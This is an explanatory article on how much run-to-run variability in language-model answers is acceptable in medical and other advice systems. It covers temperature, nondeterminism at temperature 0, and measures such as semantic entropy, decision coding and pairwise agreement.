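# How much sampling variability is acceptable in AI advice systems

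## Why the same question can get different advice

Sampling variability is the difference between a language model's answers when the model, its settings and the question all stay the same. Much of it affects only wording, but some changes the advice. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) gave six models the case of a 58-year-old man in hospital with heart failure, coronary disease and chronic kidney disease. He had been anaemic throughout his stay, and on the sixth day his haemoglobin was 6.9 grams per decilitre, just under the usual transfusion threshold of 7. The researchers asked each model in five fresh sessions whether he should have a transfusion that day. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet recommended waiting in three sessions and transfusing in two.

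A run is one complete answer to a fixed input, independent of the other answers, and a flip is a change of recommendation between two runs on the same input. A flip between transfusing and waiting has consequences for the patient, because a transfusion can overload a failing heart with fluid, while waiting leaves a man with heart disease short of red blood cells.

An advice system is any product that uses a language model to make recommendations people may act on. Examples include decision-support tools for hospital doctors, and public chatbots when people ask them about a headache or a tax return. How much sampling variability such a system can show before it becomes unfit for its use is an open question. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, because researchers have given the same short written cases, called vignettes, to both doctors and models. Clinicians also differ on identical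 cases, so a limit of zero would hold these systems to a standard that clinicians don't meet. Landon and colleagues picked a transfusion case because guidelines give limited direction on it and bedside practice varies.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model builds its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each position the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, and the process starts again with the new token added to the text. Shyr, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility of large language models*, use the standard form of the conversion:

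p(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

Here z_v is the score of token v, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. Dividing by a small T widens the gaps between scores, so the highest-scoring token gets a larger share of the probability.

Suppose there are only two possible continuations, "transfuse" and "observe". The table gives their probabilities when "transfuse" scores clearly higher and when the two scores are close.

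| Temperature | Scores 2.0 and 1.0 | Scores 2.0 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% and 27% | 52% and 48% |
| 0.5 | 88% and 12% | 55% and 45% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% and 0.005% | 73% and 27% |
| 0.01 | practically 100% and 0% | 99.995% and 0.005% |

With the clear lead, two independent runs would disagree 39% of the time at temperature 1.0 and 21% of the time at 0.5. With the close scores, they would still disagree almost half the time at 0.5. Lowering the temperature therefore reduces disagreement least when the model's preference is weakest, which is often when a second opinion would be most useful.

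Operators usually add a cut-off that discards unlikely tokens before the draw. Shyr and colleagues, for example, kept only the 30 most probable tokens at each position. This prevents gibberish but has little effect on the choice between two leading tokens, because it keeps both. Most people who consult a chatbot never see these settings, so Landon and colleagues left the temperature at each platform's default.

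### How one word can settle the recommendation

Most draws don't change the meaning of an answer, since the likely alternatives at a given position tend to differ only in phrasing. But at some positions, a single draw decides the outcome. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, called these positions forking tokens and devised a way to find them. They took a finished answer from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and at each token swapped in the model's other likely tokens, then had it complete the text many times from that point. They identified a fork wherever the spread of final answers changed abruptly from one token to the next. On one trivia question, the correct actress, Robin Tunney, remained the most common answer up to the 34th token, after which nearly every continuation named the wrong actress. Some forks occurred at words with obvious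 content, such as a date, but others occurred at punctuation marks and spaces.

GPT-3.5 is out of date, but later work shows the same pattern. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes an experiment on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, in which the researchers slightly lowered the scores of very common tokens. In one school arithmetic problem about a birthday party, the unmodified model wrote "There are 4 friends" and then a comma, and its solution left out the host. With "invited" in place of the comma, the solution included the host and was correct. The unmodified model had ranked such alternatives second or third, so ordinary sampling could have reached either solution. The paper presents only three such examples, as illustrations.

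Models that reason at length before answering have many more points at which two runs can diverge, and each step constrains the next. In the transfusion case, the models that mostly recommended transfusion relied on the threshold of 7, while those that mostly recommended waiting emphasized the risk of fluid overload and the patient's stability. A run that begins with the threshold is probably already heading toward transfusion before it states a recommendation.

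The probability of a model's final word is a poor measure of its uncertainty. As Bigelow and colleagues point out, the last few tokens follow almost with certainty from the text before them. A run that ends in "transfuse" and a run that ends in "observe" can both show a probability near 100% for the closing word, because the runs diverged several paragraphs earlier.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical answers

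At temperature 0, the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing at random, a procedure called greedy decoding. In theory, the same input should then always give the same output. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 to a large open Qwen model and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City".

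The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers with limited digits and round after each operation, so the order in which numbers are added can affect the result. On an ordinary computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A language model does a vast number of these additions for each token.

A hosted service also processes many users' requests together in a batch. For speed, its software adds numbers in a different order for small batches than for large ones, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The score of a word in one patient's answer therefore depends very slightly on how many other people sent questions at the same time, but not on what they asked.

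Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, gave a somewhat different explanation, that parallel threads on the processor finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their account and finds it incomplete. The company repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time. It argues that the computation behind a model's answer seldom includes a step whose order depends on which thread finishes first. When it installed routines that add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical, which is good evidence that varying batch sizes caused the differences.

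The two groups agree that tiny numerical differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one hardware configuration. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have" instead.

Yuan and colleagues measured such differences by running four small models in greedy mode under twelve configurations, which combined two types of graphics processor, two processor counts and three batch sizes. With the compact number format that most services use, one reasoning model's accuracy on a set of 30 competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the configurations. That figure exaggerates the usual effect, because each of the 30 problems moves the score by more than 3 points. On a larger set of mathematics problems, the standard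 deviation was only about 1 point, but the text of over 90% of the model's answers diverged somewhere between configurations. A format with more digits cut this to 2.2% but needed twice the memory and twice the time.

Different software builds can have the same effect. *Measuring Stability Beyond Accuracy in Small Open-Source Medical Large Language Models* (D'Amario, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) tested medical models of under 10 billion parameters on 91 multiple-choice questions in paediatric endocrinology (hormone disorders in children). The four best models were run in greedy mode on two computers with different versions of CUDA, the Nvidia software that runs a model's calculations on a graphics processor. Accuracy changed little, by between −2 and +4 percentage points, but the two computers gave the same answer on only 45% of the questions for the least stable model and 75% for the most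 stable.

The researchers attribute the shift to the CUDA builds, but the graphics processors also differed, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. The models were weak, answering about a third of the questions correctly, and there is no reason to expect changes of this size from a leading commercial system. The finding still shows that a clinic could replace a computer, keep the same model and settings, and get different advice on many individual cases with no change in measured accuracy.

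An example from the same study illustrates the mechanism. The researchers ran one case through two functions of the same software library, both in greedy mode. Both answers began with the same long paragraph about a small boy with an inward-turning eye after a fall. One then moved on to his unusual head shape, and the other to the need to consider more than his eyes. The first ended with a diagnosis of hypochondroplasia, a genetic disorder of bone growth, and the second with severe vitamin D deficiency, which requires different treatment. The two functions handled padding tokens differently, so rounding may not fully explain the difference.

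The company that hosts a model may also change it, or the software around it, without notice, and no setting controls this. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* compared several models on written cases, using single queries from February 2026. When the researchers revised the paper some months later, they chose not to repeat the queries because any difference might have come from an undocumented update.

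### What a fixed seed does

Software that samples at random uses a number generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same value, called the seed. Some services let users set the seed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes serving software that builds on Thinking Machines Lab's routines and returns identical answers even with random sampling switched on, with a slowdown of about 34%. Without such routines, the same seed can still give different answers because the rounding differences remain.

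Even a fixed seed that works perfectly only reproduces one draw. If the probabilities are 73% for "transfuse" and 27% for "observe", a fixed seed will return the same answer every time anybody sends exactly that text, though a different seed might return the other. The operator has picked one answer without finding out how likely the other was, and the next patient, whose description differs by a few words, effectively gets a new draw. Greedy decoding also hides this variation, because a token that leads by 52% to 48% wins every time. A fixed seed is valuable to an auditor who must reconstruct what a system told a particular person, but it doesn't show whether the advice was a close call.

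### Four kinds of variation

Reports of inconsistent advice often run together four things that have different causes and call for different tests.

| Kind of variation | What changes | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Reruns | Nothing that the user controls | Send one input many times within a short period |
| Rewordings | The phrasing or layout of the question | Send each wording many times to one model |
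| Differences between models | The model | Send one input many times to each model |
| Drift | The model or its software, over time | Repeat the whole test at later dates |

Only the first row describes sampling variability. Studying the others still requires several runs for each condition, because one answer per wording, model or date isn't enough to separate the effect of the change from chance. *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, a study of cancer treatment advice, meets this requirement by putting each case to each of four models four times.

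Running a model locally at temperature 0 is another way to isolate the effect of rewording. Hariprasad (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Large Language Models*, tested five small models this way on 600 medical questions, each phrased five ways, from formal clinical language to everyday English. On questions from the US medical licensing examination, Llama 3.2 gave the same answer to all five phrasings only 35% of the time. D'Amario and colleagues found a comparable effect when they slightly changed the instructions accompanying a question, with their three best models giving matching answers on 52% to 70% of the items. Small models are probably more sensitive to wording than large ones, so these figures are better evidence that the effect exists than of its size in large models.

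A much-quoted Oxford study shows how easily the kinds of variation get mixed together. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a scenario about a medical problem at home and decided what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they were given the full scenario directly. People who used the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing the right level of care.

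In two of the transcripts, participants sent very similar messages describing a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. One was told to lie down in a dark room, while the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

Bean and colleagues present the pair as a sign that models are sensitive to small differences in input. That may be right, but one answer to each message cannot establish it. The messages were similar but not identical, so the wording may have caused the difference. Each answer was also a single random draw, so the first participant might have received the correct advice on a second try. The trial used three models, so the two participants may also have received different advice because they had different models. Sending each message to each model a hundred times would separate these explanations. The wording would be responsible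 if one message nearly always produced the dark room advice and the other the emergency department advice, whereas a mixture of the two for both messages would point to sampling.

Variation caused by phrasing and variation caused by sampling need different remedies. Better sampling settings will not help a user whose phrasing leads the model to a wrong answer every time, and even a perfectly phrased question may still get a bad answer by chance. Both problems are likely in ordinary use. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out some of the information the model needed.

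### Repeatability, reproducibility and accuracy

Measurement science distinguishes repeatability from reproducibility, and the US Food and Drug Administration applies both terms to AI in its draft guidance on medical software. Repeatability is the agreement between results obtained under identical conditions, while reproducibility is the agreement between results obtained under different conditions fixed in advance, such as other wordings or other raters. Shyr and colleagues tested language models for both. They measured repeatability by running the same prompt 100 times on the same case with the same settings, and reproducibility by comparing the answers to five prompts that asked for different styles of diagnostic reasoning.

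Computer scientists often use "reproducibility" more loosely, to mean getting the same output again by any means. The distinction between the two terms is also less clear for hosted systems. An engineer regards a change in batch size as a change of conditions, but the user cannot see or control it and has done the same thing twice. For an advice system, it makes sense to define "identical conditions" from the user's perspective, as the same model, settings and input. Other changes on the server then count as part of the variability. Moving to another computer with a different CUDA build, as in D'Amario and colleagues' comparison, is a planned change and belongs under reproducibility.

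Accuracy, the share of answers that match a reference answer, is separate from consistency. A model can give the same wrong answer every time. In Hariprasad's tests, Gemma 2, a small Google model, was the most consistent across phrasings on all three question sets. Its accuracy, between 33% and 43.5%, was the lowest among the models trained to follow instructions. D'Amario and colleagues ran each question ten times at a low temperature of 0.3. Diabetica-7B, a model for diabetes, gave the same answer in all ten runs on 29 questions, and 16 of those answers were wrong. Shyr and colleagues generated 912,000 answers to examination questions and real rare-disease cases, and found no correlation between accuracy and either repeatability or reproducibility.

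Consistency can sometimes be a clue that a model's answer is right, though the evidence here comes from only a few questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the best model in the endocrinology study, gave the same answer ten times out of ten on 14 questions at a temperature of 1.0. It was right on 10 of them, about double its overall rate. Diabetica-o1, a model derived from Diabetica-7B, was right on 5 of the 8 questions it answered consistently, but Diabetica-7B was right on only 3 of 10.

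Average accuracy is a poor measure of consistency. When Bean and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full scenarios, 60 times each, it chose the right level of care in 64.7% of its answers. A model could get about the same score by always being right on two-thirds of the scenarios and always wrong on the rest, or by being right two-thirds of the time on every scenario. Asking again would be useless to a patient with the first kind of model but might help with the second. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* provides a smaller example, from a model that helps surgeons prepare to discuss the cost of a knee replacement. Three runs had similar average scores, yet any two of them differed on between 3% and 5% of the 408 individual classifications.

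The transfusion case is a grey-zone case, meaning that competent clinicians disagree on it because evidence or guidelines do not settle it. It therefore has no reference answer, and a model's accuracy on it is undefined. Repeatability can still be measured, and here the runs split three to two.

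## Telling a change of advice from a change of wording

Anyone who measures a model's consistency must first decide when two answers count as the same. Variation between runs is substantive if it changes the recommended action, and stylistic if it changes the wording, order or length of the answer but leaves that action the same.

Suppose a man with an irregular heartbeat stopped taking apixaban, a blood thinner, when a stomach ulcer bled. The bleeding stopped a week ago, and his doctor asks an AI system whether to restart the drug today. "Restart it today" and "Yes, resume it now" differ only in wording, while "Do not restart it today" is different advice. A reader can see the difference at once, but a study with thousands of answers needs a rule that a person or a program can apply to every answer. Depending on the rule, the same set of answers can look almost perfectly consistent or almost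 entirely inconsistent.

### Exact text match

The simplest rule counts two answers as the same only if their texts are identical, usually ignoring capitalization, punctuation and extra spaces. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) applied this rule to four small open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano. Each model answered each of 100 consumer health questions ten times at temperature 0.2, a common setting for products that need steady output. Buskila's self-agreement rate is the share of the ten runs that match the most frequent text, so it cannot fall below 0.10. The models' averages ranged from 0.11 to 0.26, and between 76% and 99% of their texts were unique.

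These figures greatly overstate how often the content changed. When Buskila asked what afibrinogenemia is, Google's Gemma 3 4B produced ten different texts. All ten described a rare inherited bleeding disorder in which the blood has little or no fibrinogen, a clotting protein. One added that the disorder often appears in infancy, and another mentioned bleeding into joints and muscles.

Text match can mistake a change of wording for a change of advice, but it never misses a change of advice, because identical texts always give the same advice. It works well when an answer has essentially one correct form. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, sent three clinical prompts to two small models 20 times each with random sampling switched on. The two open-ended prompts produced between 14 and 20 different texts. The third, which asked for a single laboratory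 value from a note, produced one text from one model and three from the other. Multiple-choice tests rely on the same principle, since they compare only the chosen letter.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors then measures how similar the texts are, with 1 for vectors that point the same way. Shyr and colleagues based their semantic repeatability score on this measure. For R runs with vectors e_1 to e_R, they average the cosine over every pair of runs and rescale the result to lie between 0 and 1:

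S = [2 / (R(R − 1))] Σ_{r<s} cos(e_r, e_s)

semantic repeatability = (S + 1) / 2

A companion score uses the model's token probabilities instead of its finished text. At each position, the researchers take the k most probable tokens and compute the entropy of their probabilities, H = −Σ p log₂ p. Entropy is 0 when one token is certain and reaches log₂ k when all k are equally likely. They average it over all positions and runs, and call the average H̄:

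internal repeatability = 1 − H̄ / log₂ k

Shyr and colleagues tested whether these scores were linked to accuracy, using doctors' existing grades of ChatGPT-4's answers to 518 exam questions. Under four of their five prompts, repeatability over the 100 runs did not differ between correctly and incorrectly diagnosed cases. Under the fifth, which encouraged intuitive reasoning, correctly diagnosed cases had higher internal repeatability.

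This result doesn't rule out a link between accuracy and how often a model changes its diagnosis, because neither score measures those changes directly. Suppose an answer has 300 tokens, and one of them decides between two diagnoses with equal probability while the rest are certain. With k set to 30, as in the study, the answer's internal repeatability is above 0.999.

The semantic score has a similar weakness, which is clearest with negation. Spaanderman, Prathaban and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction*, compared three embedding models on pairs of medical phrases. The third column of scores comes from a model trained on medical text.

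| Pair of phrases | Same meaning? | MiniLM | MPNet | EmbeddingGemma medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" | No | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| "History of diabetes" and "No history of diabetes" | No | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.97 |
| "Heart attack" and "Myocardial infarction" | Yes | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| "GIST" and "Gastro-intestinal stromal tumour" | Yes | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.71 |

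All three models placed the opposite findings about a tumour closer together than a heart attack and its medical name. Longer texts can make the problem worse, because the negation is a smaller part of the whole. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to a copy with two harmless extra words, and negating one of the two sentences raised the similarity to 0.98. Part of the reason is how textual similarity is usually defined. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition rests mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

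"Restart apixaban today" and "Do not restart apixaban today" are on the same topic. Suppose a model gives each answer in 50 of 100 runs, and the cosine between them is 0.96, as for the tumour phrases in the last column. The semantic repeatability score is then 0.99, even though the doctor is equally likely to get either recommendation. Shyr and colleagues used a different embedding model, so the exact figure would differ. They also removed filler words such as "an" and "the" before scoring. Standard lists of filler words often include "not", and removing the words on such a list would make the two recommendations identical.

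Buskila also used an embedding measure, and the average similarity between runs was between 0.94 and 0.97 for every model. Buskila concluded that the differences between runs were overwhelmingly in phrasing. That is probably right for encyclopaedic questions like the one about afibrinogenemia, but the scores only weakly support it. On the same measure, every model's answers scored about 0.85 against the reference answers, even though the models' average marks for correctness and safety from an automated grader ranged from 0.45 to 0.76. Buskila warns that even low scores on this measure tend to be high, and describes the results as variability of output, not as evidence of clinical inconsistency.

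Very different behaviour can also produce high similarity. In *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions*, Lee (2026) had three commercial models write exercise programmes for six people, 20 times each at temperature 0.

| Model | Average similarity | Different texts out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.955 | 120 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.950 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.903 | 84 |

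For a person with knee osteoarthritis and a risk of falling, GPT-4.1 and Gemini both had a similarity score of 0.984, although GPT-4.1 had written 20 different texts and Gemini only two. The score alone doesn't show this difference. Lee attributes Gemini's high score to duplicated text rather than consistent reasoning. A person who receives the same text twice has received the same advice twice, so duplication isn't a fault in itself, but it shows little about how close the model was to recommending something else.

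### Grouping by meaning

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, introduced a method that sorts answers by what they assert before measuring how much they vary. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question. The researchers used ten, at temperature 1.
2. Sort the answers into groups. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, meaning that if either is true, so is the other. A language model, GPT-3.5, made these judgments, comparing each new answer with one member of each existing group.
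3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group and rescale the totals so that they sum to 1. This gives each group c a probability P(c), and the semantic entropy is −Σ P(c) ln P(c).

Many commercial services don't reveal token probabilities. P(c) is then the share of answers that fall into the group. The researchers call this version discrete semantic entropy. With ten answers, it is 0 if all agree, 0.33 if nine agree and one differs, 0.69 for an even split between two groups, and 2.30 if no two answers agree.

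This approach handles small but decisive differences much better. "Restart" and "do not restart" contradict each other, so they belong in separate groups however many words they share. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

The researchers wanted to detect wrong answers that change arbitrarily from run to run. They tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, semantic entropy rates the correct one as more certain 79% of the time on average, compared with 69% for an entropy measure that ignores meaning. The discrete version performed about as well as the full one. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) found the same on life-science questions, where the two versions scored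 84.2% and 84.0% in one comparison. That paper's method groups answers by their embeddings instead of by entailment, which may bring back the problem with negation.

Mutual entailment can be too strict. A model that was asked when a British television service launched sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method put these answers in different groups, although the exact day probably didn't matter. In medical advice, the extra detail might not matter either, or it might be something important, such as the dose.

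Long answers are even harder to compare, because two texts with dozens of claims rarely entail each other completely. Farquhar and colleagues split biographies written by GPT-4 into separate factual claims. They used a model to write questions that each claim would answer, then measured the entropy of new answers to those questions. Treatment plans would need a similar method.

The grouping also depends on how well the model doing it judges meaning. Farquhar and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's entailment judgments agreed well with human raters' judgments. *Semantic Similarity in Radiology Reports via LLMs and NER* (2025) tested several models' similarity ratings on radiology reports that differed by a single negation, such as "broken arm" and "no broken arm". Even the best model, Llama 3.1, tended to rate such pairs as too similar. Rating similarity is a vaguer task than judging entailment,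 but the result is a good reason to check a sample of the groups by hand.

Medical researchers have since tested the method as a filter for unreliable answers. In *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 706 questions about radiology images, 15 times each, and discarded the questions with an entropy above 0.3 (using base-10 logarithms). GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 51.7% on all the questions to 76.3% on the 334 that remained. GPT-4.1's rose from 54.8% to 63.8%, with 499 remaining. The filter did badly on GPT-4o's answers about CT scans, keeping only 5 of 60 questions, and the model got only one of those right. It also let through a wrong answer, "Noncontrast MRI", which had an entropy of 0 because the model gave it consistently.

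A low entropy doesn't guarantee a single recommendation either. If nine of the 15 answers give one recommendation and six give the opposite one, the entropy on this scale is 0.29, so the question passes the filter.

Other studies in medicine have also favoured semantic entropy. It performed best overall in *Mind the Gap* (2025), which compared ways of estimating a model's uncertainty on clinical questions. *Calibrated?* (2026) used it on multiple-choice medical questions and treated each answer option as a group, so no entailment judgments were needed. The options were reshuffled before each of ten runs, so the entropy mixes sampling variability with sensitivity to the order of the options. All these studies examined how well entropy predicts errors, but they did not test whether the groups correspond to differences that a clinician would act on.

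### Coding into decision categories

In decision coding, clinicians list the possible recommendations for the choice a person faces before anyone runs the model. For the apixaban question, these might be to restart today, restart later, stop permanently, or make no clear recommendation. Writing these categories is the hardest part. A coder, who may be a person or another model, then assigns each answer to one category. The three-to-two split on the transfusion case came from this kind of coding. Of the rules that work on text, decision coding comes closest to the definition of substantive variation, because its categories are courses of action.

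Hedged advice is the most common problem. The bleeding in this case stopped a week ago, so "It would be reasonable to restart if the bleeding has stopped" amounts to a recommendation to restart, even though it sounds non-committal. A coder can classify such answers by checking the condition against the facts given in the question. If the question leaves out the relevant fact, such as how well the man's kidneys work, the answer is in effect a request for information and needs its own category.

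Some answers are too vague to code. Lee used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify the intensity of each exercise programme as low, moderate or high. In one scenario, it could not classify the intensity of Gemini's strength training in 17 of 20 programmes. Leaving these out would base the consistency figure on only three programmes, while forcing them into the nearest category would record an intensity that Gemini had not specified. Treating "unclassifiable" as a category would give 85% agreement, but only because the answers were consistently vague. It is best to report the number of such answers separately.

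Two runs can also make the same recommendation but differ in whether they include a warning. Suppose both advise restarting apixaban, but only one tells the man to seek help at once if his stools turn black, a sign of renewed bleeding. If only the main decision is coded, the two runs count as identical. Lee recorded whether each programme contained any warning, and between 94% and 99% did, depending on the model. This measure is too broad to show whether the warning was the one the person needed.

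*WHBench* (2026), a set of test questions on women's health, scores unsafe omissions separately from unsafe statements. The 22 models tested recognized urgency in 89% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. Scores for awareness of contraindications, the circumstances in which a treatment is unsafe, ranged from 18% to 94%. These ranges compare different models rather than repeated runs of the same model, but they show how much a coding scheme could miss if it recorded only whether the advice was to seek urgent care.

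Doses and timing can also change while the main recommendation stays the same. For the two healthy adults in Lee's study, Claude prescribed low-intensity strength training in 15% of programmes, moderate in 75% and high in 10%. A code for "recommends strength training" would count all of these as the same advice. Some of the spread may reflect differences between the two people, because Lee pooled their results.

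Researchers can tell a change of advice from a change of wording by coding the drug, dose, timing, conditions and warnings as separate fields and reporting agreement on each. A single figure for complete agreement is hard to compare between studies, because adding fields can lower it but never raise it. The clinicians who write the categories also need to decide in advance which differences matter. Halving the usual dose of a blood thinner probably matters, but walking for 25 minutes instead of 20 probably doesn't.

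Coding adds errors. If a coder misreads one of two equivalent answers, the advice appears to have changed, and automated graders can give different verdicts on the same text. Spaanderman and colleagues had 15 open models extract coded facts from pathology and radiology reports. On melanoma reports, the best model scored 0.81 against the reference coding, while two human annotators scored 0.76 against each other. Models can therefore do much of this work about as well as people, but human coders disagree often enough to affect measured consistency. Spaanderman and colleagues recommend coded categories over embeddings wherever negation or uncertainty matters.

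### Comparing the action taken

Some systems act on their own advice. An agent, a model that can operate other software, may search a patient's records and then order a test or a drug, and these actions can be compared directly. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this by having an agent repeat each task several times with identical inputs, a method they call same-input rerun. Their 50 tasks came from MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system for testing agents, and included recording a blood pressure, requesting a referral, and ordering magnesium if a patient's level was low.

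Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, did each task five times at a temperature of 0.05 and five times at 0.7, for a total of 1,000 runs. The researchers had compressed both models to run on a single consumer graphics card.

Under the researchers' main rule, two runs match only if they send the same set of orders, with the same full content, to the same addresses on the record server, so a run with no order differs from a run with one. A narrower comparison covers only clinical content, such as the drug, dose, test code or recorded value. It ignores timestamps and the readable labels attached to codes, so "Orthopaedic surgical referral" and "Orthopedic surgery referral" match if they share a code. If the researchers had counted the labels as clinical content, the number of Llama's tasks with differing content at the lower temperature would have risen from 0 to 10 out of 21.

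To test whether the address mattered, the researchers sent an identical order to two addresses that the agents had used. The server created the order at one and rejected it at the other. MedAgentBench reports success for any readable request without carrying out the order, so an agent that used the wrong address saw no error.

The table counts tasks, and the rows below the first cover only those in which at least one run placed an order.

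| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed in any way | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Addresses differed | 3 | 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail result changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

Llama at the higher temperature was inconsistent on all 43 tasks in which it placed an order. In 22 of them, MedAgentBench's pass or fail result was the same in all five runs, so a researcher who looked only at the results would have seen no variation. In one blood pressure task, one run entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure (the higher reading), another entered 118 under the code for diastolic pressure (the lower reading), and a third entered 77 under the diastolic code. In a magnesium task, one run ordered a gram of the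 drug, while another filed an observation instead.

In 38 tasks across all four columns, the orders differed but the result didn't. In 36 of them the agent failed every time, and in the other two only the labels differed, so no agent passed a task all five times while changing what it ordered. The study therefore shows that weak agents fail in different ways from run to run, which their scores don't reflect, but not that a competent agent would give the same patient different treatment on different occasions.

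The rates apply only to these models, which passed between 18% and 31% of their runs. The number of tasks with at least one difference grows with the number of runs, so the researchers also report the share of pairs of runs that disagree.

Some of the variation came from formatting errors rather than clinical judgment. In each of three referral tasks, Qwen placed the referral in four of five runs but failed in the other because it formatted the request incorrectly. The patient would have gone without a referral, just as if the agent had decided against one. Comparing the agents' actions catches this kind of failure, which comparing their stated recommendations could miss. But this method can't be used for a chatbot that only gives advice, and it leaves out any explanation or warning that accompanies an order.

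### Four answers to one question

Suppose a model gives these four answers to the apixaban question:

- **A:** "Restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily today."
- **B:** "Yes, he can resume the blood thinner now, at 5 mg twice a day."
- **C:** "Do not restart apixaban 5 mg twice daily today."
- **D:** "Restart apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily today."

For the last row of the table, assume that the system also places the order it recommends.

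| Rule | Answers that count as the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text | None | Self-agreement of 0.25, the lowest possible with four runs |
| Embedding similarity | No groups, only a score for each pair | Probably a high average, with A closer to C and D than to B |
| Meaning | A and B | Three groups, with a discrete semantic entropy of 1.04 |
| Main decision | A, B and D | Three for restarting, one against |
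| Decision and dose | A and B | Two for 5 mg, one for 2.5 mg, one against restarting |
| Action | A and B | Two identical orders, one order for half the dose, one run with no order |

Exact matching counts the harmless rewording in B as a difference, and coding only the main decision misses the halved dose in D. The rules based on meaning, on decision and dose, and on action all give the same result here, but their results would differ if B also told the man to seek help at once for black stools. A would no longer entail B, so grouping by meaning would split the two, even though the orders would still be identical. Whether the added warning makes the variation substantive depends on who reads the answer. A patient at home might act on it, while a specialist in bleeding disorders would already know it.

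## Measures of agreement across repeated runs

After a coder has sorted the answers into categories, the same counts can produce very different consistency figures. Suppose a model answers the apixaban question ten times, and eight runs recommend restarting the drug today while two recommend against it. A researcher could truthfully report a consistency of 0.80, 0.64 or 0.36.

### Ten runs on a yes-or-no case

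| Measure | Calculation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority share | 8 / 10 | 0.80 | How often does a user get the model's most common recommendation? |
| Pairwise agreement | 29 / 45 | 0.64 | How often do two users with the same question get the same recommendation? |
| Entropy | −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 | 0.72 bits | How evenly do the answers spread over the options? |
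| Outcome consistency | (2 × 0.8 − 1)² | 0.36 | How far is the model from a coin toss? |
| Chance that five runs are not unanimous | 1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵ | 0.67 | How likely is a five-run test to find any disagreement? |

Suppose eight of ten runs favour an option and two oppose it. The ten runs form 45 pairs. The eight in favour make 28 agreeing pairs and the two against make one more, so 29 pairs, or about 64%, agree. This pairwise agreement is lower than the 80% majority share because two users get different advice whenever exactly one of them receives the minority answer.

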